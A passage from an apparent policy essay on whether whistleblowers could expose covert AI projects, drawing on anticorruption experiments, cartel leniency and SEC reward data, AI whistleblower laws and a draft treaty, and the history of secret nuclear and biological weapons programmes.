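Olken also found signs that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another. Auditors did not check who got the jobs, and in audited villages the relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road (the average for all households was 30 percent). He admits that some officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. If it was corruption, an AI inspectorate should expect violators to move their effort into whatever the inspectors don't measure.

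The auditors seem to have been fairly honest, since their scores matched those of Olken's engineers reasonably well. But this was a single round of audits, and Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors they met repeatedly. He suggests rotating them. An AI company would have the same opportunity with inspectors who were embedded there for years.

### Neighbours as monitors

Olken's other experiment tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Officials had to account for the money at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations in each of about 400 villages. In half of the villages, they attached an anonymous comment form, which villagers could return to a sealed box.

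Attendance rose by about 40 percent, and villagers returned roughly 140 completed forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who exposes stolen wages may get them back, while someone who exposes stolen gravel shares the benefit of a better road with the whole village. Reporting a covert AI project is like reporting stolen gravel. The danger may be enormous, but it is spread over everyone, so a neighbour who reports the project gains no more than one who leaves it to somebody else.

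The comment forms worked only when they bypassed the local officials. Missing spending fell by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed out the forms, although the fall is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out, and the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to their friends. An informer who can report only to someone close to the violator is in much the same position as villagers who had to get their forms from the neighbourhood heads.

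Anonymous reports may also help by showing people that others share their views. The forms didn't make villagers any more likely to raise corruption at the meetings, but they did make the meetings more likely to take serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing an official, though only by 1.5 percentage points. Olken thinks people who heard the comments read out realised that others agreed with them, and were then more willing to back a challenger. Insiders at a covert project might also stay silent because each wrongly believes the rest are loyal.

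### Reporting a crime you took part in

Villagers who complained about a road had usually done nothing wrong, but a person who reports paying a bribe is confessing to a crime. Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Letting the briber go free*, tested a rule that punishes the official who takes a bribe but gives the person who pays it immunity.

The participants were students from three universities in Hyderabad, who played officials and citizens. ISBInsight, the magazine of the Indian School of Business, published the main numbers in an article by one of the researchers. When both sides were liable, 38 percent of officials demanded a bribe and 25 percent of citizens reported a demand. When the citizen had immunity, 24 percent of officials demanded a bribe and 59 percent of citizens reported one. If the reporting rates apply to citizens who faced a demand, immunity reduced the share of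 encounters with an unreported demand from about 29 percent to about 10 percent.

Abbink and his colleagues warn that the effect shrinks if the official can retaliate or the citizen has little to gain from reporting. Both are likely in ordinary life. Somebody who reports a clerk today may need another permit from the same office next year, and an insider who reports a criminal project may fear more serious retaliation.

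The kind of bribe also differs. The experiment dealt with harassment bribes, which officials extort from people who are entitled to a service. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) contrast these with collusive bribes, which guilty people offer to escape a just punishment. A covert AI project would pay collusive bribes, and its leaders would not want to report an official who was protecting them. Giving the leaders immunity would just make bribery safer. It would make more sense to offer immunity to the accountant who recorded the payment or the driver who delivered it.

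Price-fixing cartels are a closer match, since every member is guilty and benefits from silence. Many competition authorities offer leniency to a member who reports the others. In the experiments, students act as rival firms, decide whether to discuss prices illegally, and then compete for customers.

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, point out that leniency could backfire by giving cartel members a way to punish each other. A firm that considers undercutting its partners knows that they can report it and escape the penalty themselves, and this threat may keep the cartel together. The paper's game lasted only one round, and Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) argue that this probably makes leniency look more effective than it is, since nobody has to worry about losing future cooperation. They therefore had the same participants play each other repeatedly.

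Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, also used repeated play. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but those that formed charged higher prices. Participants were apparently willing to pay a fine to punish a partner who had cheated, so the law helped them enforce their illegal agreement. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When the experimenters offered rewards for reporting, participants systematically reported their cartels and prices fell.

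The threat to report a disloyal partner is probably weaker in a covert AI project than in a cartel. Once one firm undercuts the others, the cartel is already failing, so they lose little by going to the authorities. If an engineer leaves a covert project, the remaining members still have a project to protect, and reporting the engineer would expose it. Leniency is therefore less likely to hold such a group together, although people who join despite it may be unusually committed.

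### Paying people to inform

Rewards may overcome the fear and indifference that stop people from reporting, but they may also offend people who would have reported for free. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment on this question, about employees whose firm breaks the law in a way that harms the public. Some participants could earn money by reporting, and some knew that other people would judge their decision.

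Butler and colleagues found that money made reporting significantly more likely and did little to displace other motives. Social judgment encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public did not. If this carries over to AI restrictions, a state that wants informers should explain to the public why the forbidden work is dangerous, because an engineer whose friends think the law is absurd will expect their contempt for informing.

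Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, got a less encouraging result outside the laboratory. He asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work, and offered some of them money for reporting an absence. He separately varied whether they expected the reports to have consequences, and showed some of them examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face. He found that payment could reduce reporting, because people disliked taking money for harming a colleague.

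The two results are compatible, because laboratory participants are mostly strangers who will never meet again, whereas Fiorin's employees knew the people they might hurt. Members of a covert project would know each other at least as well. But Fiorin studied absence from work, and an insider who believed that a project could kill people might have fewer scruples about accepting a reward for reporting it.

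One possible remedy is to offer prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these rewards made people more willing to report and motivated them about as well as cash did. They also found weak evidence that the rewards worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral. Such rewards might suit a well-paid engineer who feels guilty, but they would not help a guard who expects to lose his job.

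### Larger stakes and loyal members

In Gujarat, a factory paid about $300 for a false report, while the covert project in the earlier bribery example stood to lose $1 billion. No researcher can offer officials bribes on that scale, so nobody knows from experiments how many would refuse. Harsher punishments and the fear of a catastrophe would make officials more likely to refuse, but these trials did not test them either.

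Laboratory reporting rates clearly do not apply to real secrets. In Hyderabad, 59 percent of citizens with immunity reported a demand. The highest leak rate that Grimes derived from real scandals is about 1 in 4,000 per insider per year, roughly 2,400 times lower. The two figures measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the design of the game. Players are told they can report and must decide whether to do so, while an employee in a real organisation may go for years without seriously considering it.

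It is safer to use the experiments only to estimate the direction of an effect and perhaps its rough size. Immunity multiplied reporting in Hyderabad by about 2.4. If it raised Grimes's highest leak rate by the same factor, the chance that a project with 1,000 insiders would be exposed within five years would rise from 66 to 89 percent. At his lowest rate, the chance would rise from 2 to only about 5 percent. The reform could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the leak rate, which cannot be estimated from the experiments.

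The effect might also be smaller among people who have chosen to join a covert project. Experimenters assign participants to groups at random so that the groups are similar in character, whereas the organisers of a secret project would recruit friends and believers and avoid anyone who sympathised with the law. Guards, builders and suppliers are harder to select this way, so the results probably apply better to them than to the core researchers.

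State projects are even further from anything economists have tested. The Gujarat regulator had asked for help reforming its audits, and Indonesia's audit agency carried out the audits Olken needed. Field trials of enforcement generally depend on such cooperation, and a government running a secret AI programme would have no reason to offer it.

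## What rewards and protection have done to informing

An employee who exposes an employer risks much more than a student in a bribery game. The best records of who takes that risk come from American business. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it.

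In 64 cases the company itself revealed the wrongdoing, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came next with 14.5 percent. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, exposed about 7 percent.

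Insiders exposed one in six of the frauds. Many of those who detected the rest relied on accounts, share prices and public filings. A covert AI project would make none of this information public, so enforcers would depend on employees and suppliers much more heavily than the SEC does.

Employees who exposed a fraud usually suffered for it. In well over a third of the 27 employee cases, the informer stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, driven them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't do it again. These employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who kept quiet may well have expected worse. Half of the outside auditors who revealed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by somebody else.

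The informers' motives were mixed. About a third of the named employees seem to have feared sharing the blame if they stayed silent. Twenty-nine percent of the cases also involved a wrongful dismissal lawsuit, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employees for complaining or they had complained in revenge for being fired. An enforcer who listened only to informers with pure motives would lose a lot of good information.

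### A share of the money

The US False Claims Act lets a private person who exposes a fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. It matters most in industries such as healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues tested two other explanations, that people in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing and that healthcare firms have fewer layers of management.

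The numbers behind it are small, though. The percentages imply about 17 healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed seven. They also cover only frauds that came to light, so the healthcare figure could be high because journalists and analysts are bad at finding fraud in hospitals. For seven employee cases to make up only 14 percent of the total, other people would have had to find about 43 healthcare frauds, and they found about ten. Either money brought employees forward, or around 30 healthcare frauds that outsiders would have found in another industry stayed hidden. The first seems more likely, but court records can't rule out the second because they don't include frauds that nobody exposed.

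In the three cases in the sample that had settled, the informers collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although such suits can take five or ten years. Where the Act did not apply, informers could earn little. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, took what he knew to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got one small consulting contract in return.

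Protection without payment seems to have done less to encourage informing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. They had only about two years of data after the Act, so they could have missed a slow improvement.

### How the SEC pays for tips

In 2010 Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in general. Anyone who volunteers original information gets 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects as a result, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Informers who report through a lawyer can hide their names even from the SEC until they collect an award.

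According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 of about 24,980 tips the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Excluding their tips, the total rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

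Awards fell over the same period. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for fiscal 2023 and $255 million for 2024. In 2025 the SEC awarded a little over $60 million to 48 people, or about $1.25 million each. A few huge awards dominate the totals, so the fall may not mean the agency has become less generous. Either way, the odds look poor to an employee weighing the risk. Even excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the SEC made about one award for every 300 tips, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

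Critics worry that rewards encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder lawsuits were rarer in healthcare, where employees could claim rewards, than in other industries. This is only mildly reassuring, because a false tip that an investigator rejects never becomes a lawsuit. The SEC's figures are also inconclusive. It barred five people from its programme in 2025, but for repeatedly claiming awards without any plausible basis, which is different from lying about a crime.

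The time needed to sort tips is easier to estimate. At half an hour each, the 12,000 tips from two people would keep about three officials busy for a year. The SEC can manage that. An international agency with 20 challenge inspections a year in each country could not spare many of them for malicious reports, and a rival government that wanted to see inside a foreign data centre would have good reason to send some.

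A percentage reward also tempts informers to wait. If a fraud would bring $10 million in sanctions today and $20 million next year, an informer who expects 30 percent can have $3 million now or $6 million later. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. It also normally pays the full 30 percent when the award would be below $5 million, unless the informer delayed, took part in the offence or interfered with the company's own reporting system. Informers also have a reason to hurry because a colleague may report first. Delay is a much worse problem with a dangerous AI project than with a fraud, since no fine collected later can undo the harm. A reward that shrank with every month of silence would remove the temptation to wait, but it would also give an insider who had already hesitated for a year less reason to report.

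People who took part in misconduct can still receive a reward for reporting it. In 2025 the SEC reduced four awards because the informer had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. An accountant or engineer on a covert project would almost always be in that position, so a scheme that paid only innocent informers would exclude most of the people who know about the project.

The harder problem is how to fund the rewards. One SEC informer gave investigators a great deal of help in 2025 and received nothing, because the agency had collected no money from the violator. A covert AI project might have no profits to seize, and a 16-chip cluster, the limit MIRI proposes, costs only about $500,000, half the minimum sanction for a reward under the SEC's rules. A thousand H100s would be worth about $31 million at the same price per chip, enough to fund a reward of $3 million to $9 million if the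 state confiscated them and the law let informers share the proceeds. Tying the reward to the project's danger would make more sense, and the state would have to pay it from taxes.

### Cartels that confess

The US Justice Department introduced a leniency programme for price-fixing cartels in 1978. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation began.

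*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analysed all the charges the department brought in cartel cases over 20 years. Detections rose after the reform and then fell below their earlier level, according to the summary of Miller's results in *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information* (Marvão, 2014). Miller's theory is that leniency first exposed more existing cartels and then deterred firms from forming new ones.

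If the authorities get better at catching cartels while firms go on forming as many as before, the number caught each year should settle at or above its old level. The fall below that level suggests that there were fewer cartels to catch. But the remaining cartels may instead have learnt to hide better, and the court records include only those that were caught. Miller claims only that his tests are consistent with better detection and deterrence.

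The design of the offer seems to matter. The European Commission's first leniency programme, in 1996, was less detailed and generally less generous, and an economist whose work Marvão reviews found that detections did not immediately rise after it began. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm that brought it evidence before an investigation. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, reports that the share of detected cartels in which a member had come forward before the investigation nearly tripled after this change, from 24 percent.

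Most cartel members don't seem to be in a hurry to confess, although officials like to describe leniency as a race. Zhou cites other economists' estimates that 80 to 90 percent of American applications arrived after an investigation had opened. In Europe the figure was 54 percent (184 of 338). Successive applications from the same cartel came 32 weeks apart on average. *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) found that firms often applied long after their cartel had collapsed.

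One economic model that Zhou describes offers a reason. In it, nobody confesses when the chance of detection is low, because silence is safe, but everyone rushes to confess first when the chance is high. Zhou's own results fit this quite well. A surprise inspection in one market increased the rate of confession in other markets where some of the same firms were fixing prices, though not in the inspected market itself. Of 176 applications from cartels with overlapping members, 78 came within six months of a raid on a related cartel.

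Leniency works best for an enforcer who is already catching people. If police found one covert AI project, the chip dealers and contractors who had also supplied a second might well report it. But leniency would do little to expose the first project, because participants in a project that nobody suspects would have little reason to report it.

Penalties also affect who informs. In Marvão's model, the cartel member facing the largest fine reports first, as long as it thinks conviction is likely enough. In her data, repeat offenders and cartel leaders were more often the first to report. If people behave like firms, the head of a covert project, who faces the longest sentence, could be more likely to inform than a guard. American leniency rules exclude ringleaders from immunity. That seems just, but a government desperate to stop a project might prefer to offer its leader immunity anyway.

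Zhou estimates that the cartels the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2012 had survived for nearly eight years on average, even though leniency was available for many of those years. That average excludes cartels that were never caught, some of which may have lasted longer. An informer who came forward in year eight would probably be far too late to stop a covert AI project.

### The rules for AI insiders

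As of December 2026, American law protects some AI employees who report dangers but offers them no special reward. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it does not extend to an electrician or a chip supplier.

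The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, according to *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. The bill covers reports of security vulnerabilities and specific threats to public health or safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs. The bill doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of any fine, and the Sarbanes-Oxley record suggests that protection alone may not bring many people forward.

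Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would add financial rewards for people who report chip smuggling, on the model of the SEC programme. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025. Both federal bills were before Congress that year, and either will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Most dangerous AI research is legal, so a law that protects people who report crimes does little for an engineer whose employer is taking a reckless but lawful risk. *Silicon Sentinels*, an article by three lawyers and researchers that the AI Whistleblower Initiative summarises, therefore proposes protecting disclosures about mass casualties or large economic damage even when nobody has broken a law. A ban would simplify matters, because an employee could point to the rule that the project was breaking.

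It would also require employees to break the habit of complaining inside their own company first. About 75 percent of the people who won SEC awards in 2021 had done so. This is sensible at an ordinary firm, and the federal bill encourages it. But in a covert project, the manager who hears the complaint is one of the criminals, and may destroy the evidence or the informer's career before the police find out.

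### Informing on a state

The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to protect insiders even when the violator is their own government. Article X covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who give credible information in good faith about hidden chips, forbidden research or false declarations. They can report to the treaty's international agency or to any member state. The article also protects relatives and close associates who helped the informer or are in danger because of the report.

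Members would have to protect informers from dismissal, blacklisting, violence, imprisonment and visa cancellation. Non-disclosure agreements would be void wherever they blocked a protected report. The agency would accept anonymous reports, and anyone who revealed an informer's identity without authority would violate the treaty. Members would also have to offer informers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit.

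On paper this is far more generous than SB 53. It protects the electrician and the supplier, and asylum for the family removes one of the simplest ways to silence somebody. The text mentions "incentives" but specifies no payment. That looks like a serious omission, because an engineer who informs would give up a career and a country, possibly for good.

The protections are also weakest when the government itself is the violator, which is when informers would need them most. Each member would run its own domestic reporting channel, linked to the agency's, so informers would be reporting the government to itself. Asylum would help only people who could leave, and the government controls the border. Mistreating an informer would itself be a violation, but a state already hiding a forbidden AI project might not worry much about a second charge.

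A report on verifying AI agreements, summarised by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, casts doubt on whistleblower programmes in national security for similar reasons. A government can hide a violation from most of its staff, choose loyal people for the roles that require knowing about it, and intimidate anyone whose loyalty wavers.

A more basic objection to paying informers is that their own state may regard them as traitors. Passing secrets to foreigners is a crime almost everywhere, and a foreign government that pays an engineer for them is spying. Edward Snowden, the source of the PRISM leak, has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces espionage charges in the United States. On Manifund, a site where people seek funding for projects, Samuel Shadrach proposes a guide for AI insiders that assumes they would have to break American law and flee. This is one person's opinion, but it shows how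 a potential informer might see the choice.

Supporters of the treaty can answer that its members would have agreed in advance to treat such reports as legal. *Article X* counts criminal charges as retaliation. A government that intended to obey the treaty would have little to fear from informers, so the other members would have good reason to suspect one that refused to change its secrecy laws.

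That answer is weaker than it sounds, because a government can obey an AI treaty and still have legitimate secrets. An engineer in a military data centre might reveal a missile design while reporting illegal training, and even a law-abiding state would want to prosecute that disclosure. Many of the engineer's colleagues would agree with the state, and the laboratory work on social judgment suggests that people are less willing to inform when those around them disapprove. A reward from a rival power could make this worse, because it makes it easy to dismiss an informer who acted on conscience as greedy.

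Anonymity solves part of the problem, but it protects insiders better when many other people know the same secret. Someone who reports a hall full of chips is hard to identify if 2,000 builders and technicians know it exists. But if only six people know which algorithm the researchers are using, the government has only six people to question when it looks for the informer.

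## Secret weapons programmes and how they were found

Since the 1940s several governments have built nuclear or biological weapons in secret, some through programmes that employed tens of thousands of people. These programmes test the argument about insiders under harsher conditions than a laboratory can, because people who talked risked prison or death.

The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes a leak from somebody who knows the secret as the surest way to find a hidden stock of weapons. It argues that informers are likely to be even more useful against hidden factories, since even an experienced state would need several hundred people to build and run them, and a single defector could expose the programme.

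The table outlines nine cases. "Hidden" mostly means hidden from the public, as some foreign governments knew much earlier.

| Programme | Insiders | Hidden | What exposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US atomic bomb) | Nearly 129,000 at its peak | 1942–45 | Soviet spies on the staff; the public learned from the bombing of Hiroshima | The Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949 |
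| Israel's plutonium plant at Dimona | About 2,700 on the site, 150 in the secret part | 1960s–1986 | A technician told a newspaper | Israel jailed him and kept its weapons |
| Soviet biological weapons | Up to 65,000 | 1972–89 | The director of an institute defected | Denials, an admission in 1992, incomplete access |
| Taiwan's nuclear programme | Unclear | 1970s–1988 | A deputy director worked for the CIA | The US made Taiwan close it |
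| South Africa's atomic bombs | About 1,000 in all, at most 300 at once | 1970s–1993 | The government announced it | Inspectors checked that it had ended |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 27,000 | 1981–91 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors | Inspectors destroyed it |
| A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, which supplied Libya | Unclear | 1980s–2003 | Western spies, helped by an insider | Libya gave up its programme; Pakistan pardoned Khan |
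| Iran's uranium enrichment | Unclear | 1985–2002 | An exile group's press conference | Inspections, sanctions, a deal, air strikes |
| Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas (Japanese sect) | A small core among about 10,000 followers | 1993–95 | Its own attacks | Police raided it two days after the worst one |

### How thousands of people kept quiet

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research and production sites across the whole programme.

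Most of the staff knew only part of what the programme was doing. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know its offensive purpose. Managers told outsiders and junior staff that the institute did civilian work, and told a middle group that it was developing defences against an enemy's germs. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks that even in the military's General Staff only a few people knew of the plans to expand the programme. He says it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

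The cover stories may not have fooled many people. One of the programme's senior scientists later said that only a baby could have failed to understand what the work was for. But the state also gave its scientists a reason to continue. Everyone Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the United States was secretly doing the same research. Some found this crude. Still, an insider who believes that the enemy is cheating has much less reason to inform, and a government running a covert AI project would probably tell its engineers the same about its rivals.

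The estimated leak rate for this programme depends on how many of its people knew the secret. If all 65,000 did, Grimes's method gives a leak probability of about 0.6 in a million per person per year, well below his lowest estimate. If the share who knew was the same as at Vector, the method gives about 90 in a million. Compartmentalisation could therefore have made the programme as unlikely to leak as one 140 times smaller, even if nobody was especially loyal.

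Iraq relied more on fear. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that its nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers between 1981 and 1991, and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. When inspectors arrived after the Gulf War, they found a factory that had put Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. No insider seems to have told a foreign government about the factory before the war. If all 27,000 people had known for ten years, even Grimes's lowest leak rate would have given about a two in three chance of exposure. Most probably knew very little, and those who knew more had seen what Saddam Hussein's police did to suspected traitors and their families.

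Regular inspections did not help, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked only at what Iraq had declared. They checked its highly enriched uranium in November 1990. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted they had planned to divert the uranium after that visit and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991.

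The Manhattan Project was larger than either programme, but lasted only three years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the FBI checked every employee's background and how scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Even so, in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a forbidden town in New Mexico run by a scientist called Oppenheimer, but hardly anybody followed it up.

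Soviet intelligence was much better informed than the American public. At least four people with access to the Manhattan Project, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed it secrets. When President Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that he had a new weapon, Stalin already knew. Four informers is a very low rate, roughly ten per million person-years if the project is assumed to have been at full size throughout, but the Soviet Union needed only one or two good ones.

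### Who talks, and to whom

Like Fuchs and Hall, insiders who expose a state's secret programme usually go to a foreign government, because their own government is keeping the secret.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas says March) during a business trip to France. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (now better known as Ken Alibek), fled to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. In Taiwan, Chang Hsien-yi secretly worked for the CIA while he was deputy director of the nuclear research institute. He escaped to the United States in January 1988.

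Iraq's informers came forward only after it had lost the Gulf War. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from September 1991, says that at least three officials had fled to allied intelligence agencies since February. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

Most of these people were unusually senior, which weakens the version of the argument that relies on guards and builders. A director understands the whole programme and can sometimes travel abroad, while a guard may suspect something but have no evidence, foreign contacts or passport. Historians may also have forgotten the junior informers, since a director's defection makes a better story. Even so, the record offers little evidence that every electrician on a state project is a serious threat to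 its secrecy.

Mordechai Vanunu was the most famous exception. He was a technician in the part of Dimona where Israel made plutonium for bombs, and he took about 60 photographs there. In 1986 he gave his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. Before the paper published it, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and kidnapped him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. The photographs convinced independent experts that his story was true, but no government punished Israel. Israel had not broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never joined it.

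Frits Veerman had no more success reporting to his employer. In the early 1970s he was a technician at a Dutch engineering firm, where he worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Veerman noticed secret drawings of uranium centrifuges at Khan's home and informed his managers. They told him to keep quiet, and he later lost his job. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used what he had learned to help the country build a nuclear bomb. He then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

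The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets insiders report to any member state. On this record, that is likely to be far more useful than the treaty's domestic reporting channels, but it also means the scheme would rely on spies more than its legal language suggests. Pasechnik and Chang needed foreign agencies that could protect them and governments willing to use what they said. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as ready to use but of unclear effectiveness.

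### Years between a warning and a response

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Western officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. According to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001), his account added to the suspicion ten years later, but officials were cautious about it at first because they knew little about him.

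Once they believed him, British and American leaders and diplomats protested privately to Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, as Leitenberg recounts. They kept the protests private because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer who was already in trouble. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme and promised to dismiss the officers who ran it, but he left them in their posts. Talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

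The prospect of inspections may have had as much effect as the defector. As early as November 1986, the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its germ stockpiles because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants, but it planned to keep the rest of the programme.

Experts lost time in Iraq because American analysts had discounted the possibility that the country was enriching uranium with electromagnetic machines, which the United States had found slow and inefficient in the 1940s. After the war, an Iraqi engineer revealed that a large set of these machines had survived the bombing. Inspectors still had to find the equipment, which Iraqi crews had buried, dug up and moved around in convoys. According to the Federation of American Scientists, soldiers kept the inspectors waiting at the front gate of a camp while lorries left by the back, and fired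 warning shots when the inspectors photographed the lorries.

In July 1991 the Iraqi government was still writing to the United Nations about its "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. After Kamel defected four years later, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, exportcontrols.info reports. The IAEA says Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family, where they found more than a hundred trunks and boxes of papers and materials. Iraq seems to have wanted to blame him for the concealment before he could reveal it.

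The scholarly history *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* argues that inspectors destroyed Iraq's nuclear capability in 1992 largely in spite of American intelligence agencies. The inspectors succeeded because Iraq had just lost a war and had to admit them as a condition of the ceasefire, and nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China.

Sometimes a government knows about a secret programme but waits in order to learn more. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked his country not to arrest Khan in the 1970s because it wanted to follow him. Nearly 30 years later, the CIA and its British counterpart had infiltrated his network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for Khan, says he tipped off the CIA about a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which the authorities diverted to Italy in October 2003. Libya was already negotiating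 with Britain and the United States, and it renounced its programme that December. Waiting worked in Libya, which was still years from a bomb, but not in North Korea, which tested one in 2006. Leaving a source in place to learn more would be much riskier with an AI project that could finish within a year or two.

Exposing a secret programme may also fail to settle whether anybody broke a rule. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a partly built enrichment plant at Natanz. Western intelligence agencies had apparently been watching the site already, and some journalists suspect that one of them gave the group its information. The IAEA concluded in 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. Iran had certainly broken its agreement with the agency by secretly testing centrifuges elsewhere, but it could argue that the Natanz plant was legal because the old rules required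 it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

Taiwan is the clearest success. The United States protected the island from China, so it could insist that Taiwan close its research reactor, and Taiwan did so within months of Chang's escape. All four premises held, and the programme ended without a bomb. But the violator was a small government that could not risk losing its only powerful ally.

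Baker (2023) reviews the nuclear record more systematically in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He finds that the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that every weapons programme behind them was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The strongest of the later systems have had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but a state can still build a weapon after its programme is discovered. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992, 14 years before its first test. Baker also notes that uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

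### A private group and an honest police force

Relying on informers should work best against a private group in a country with honest police. Japan in the early 1990s was such a country, and its police failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo in time.

Aum, a religious sect, tried to make the nerve gas sarin on an industrial scale. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

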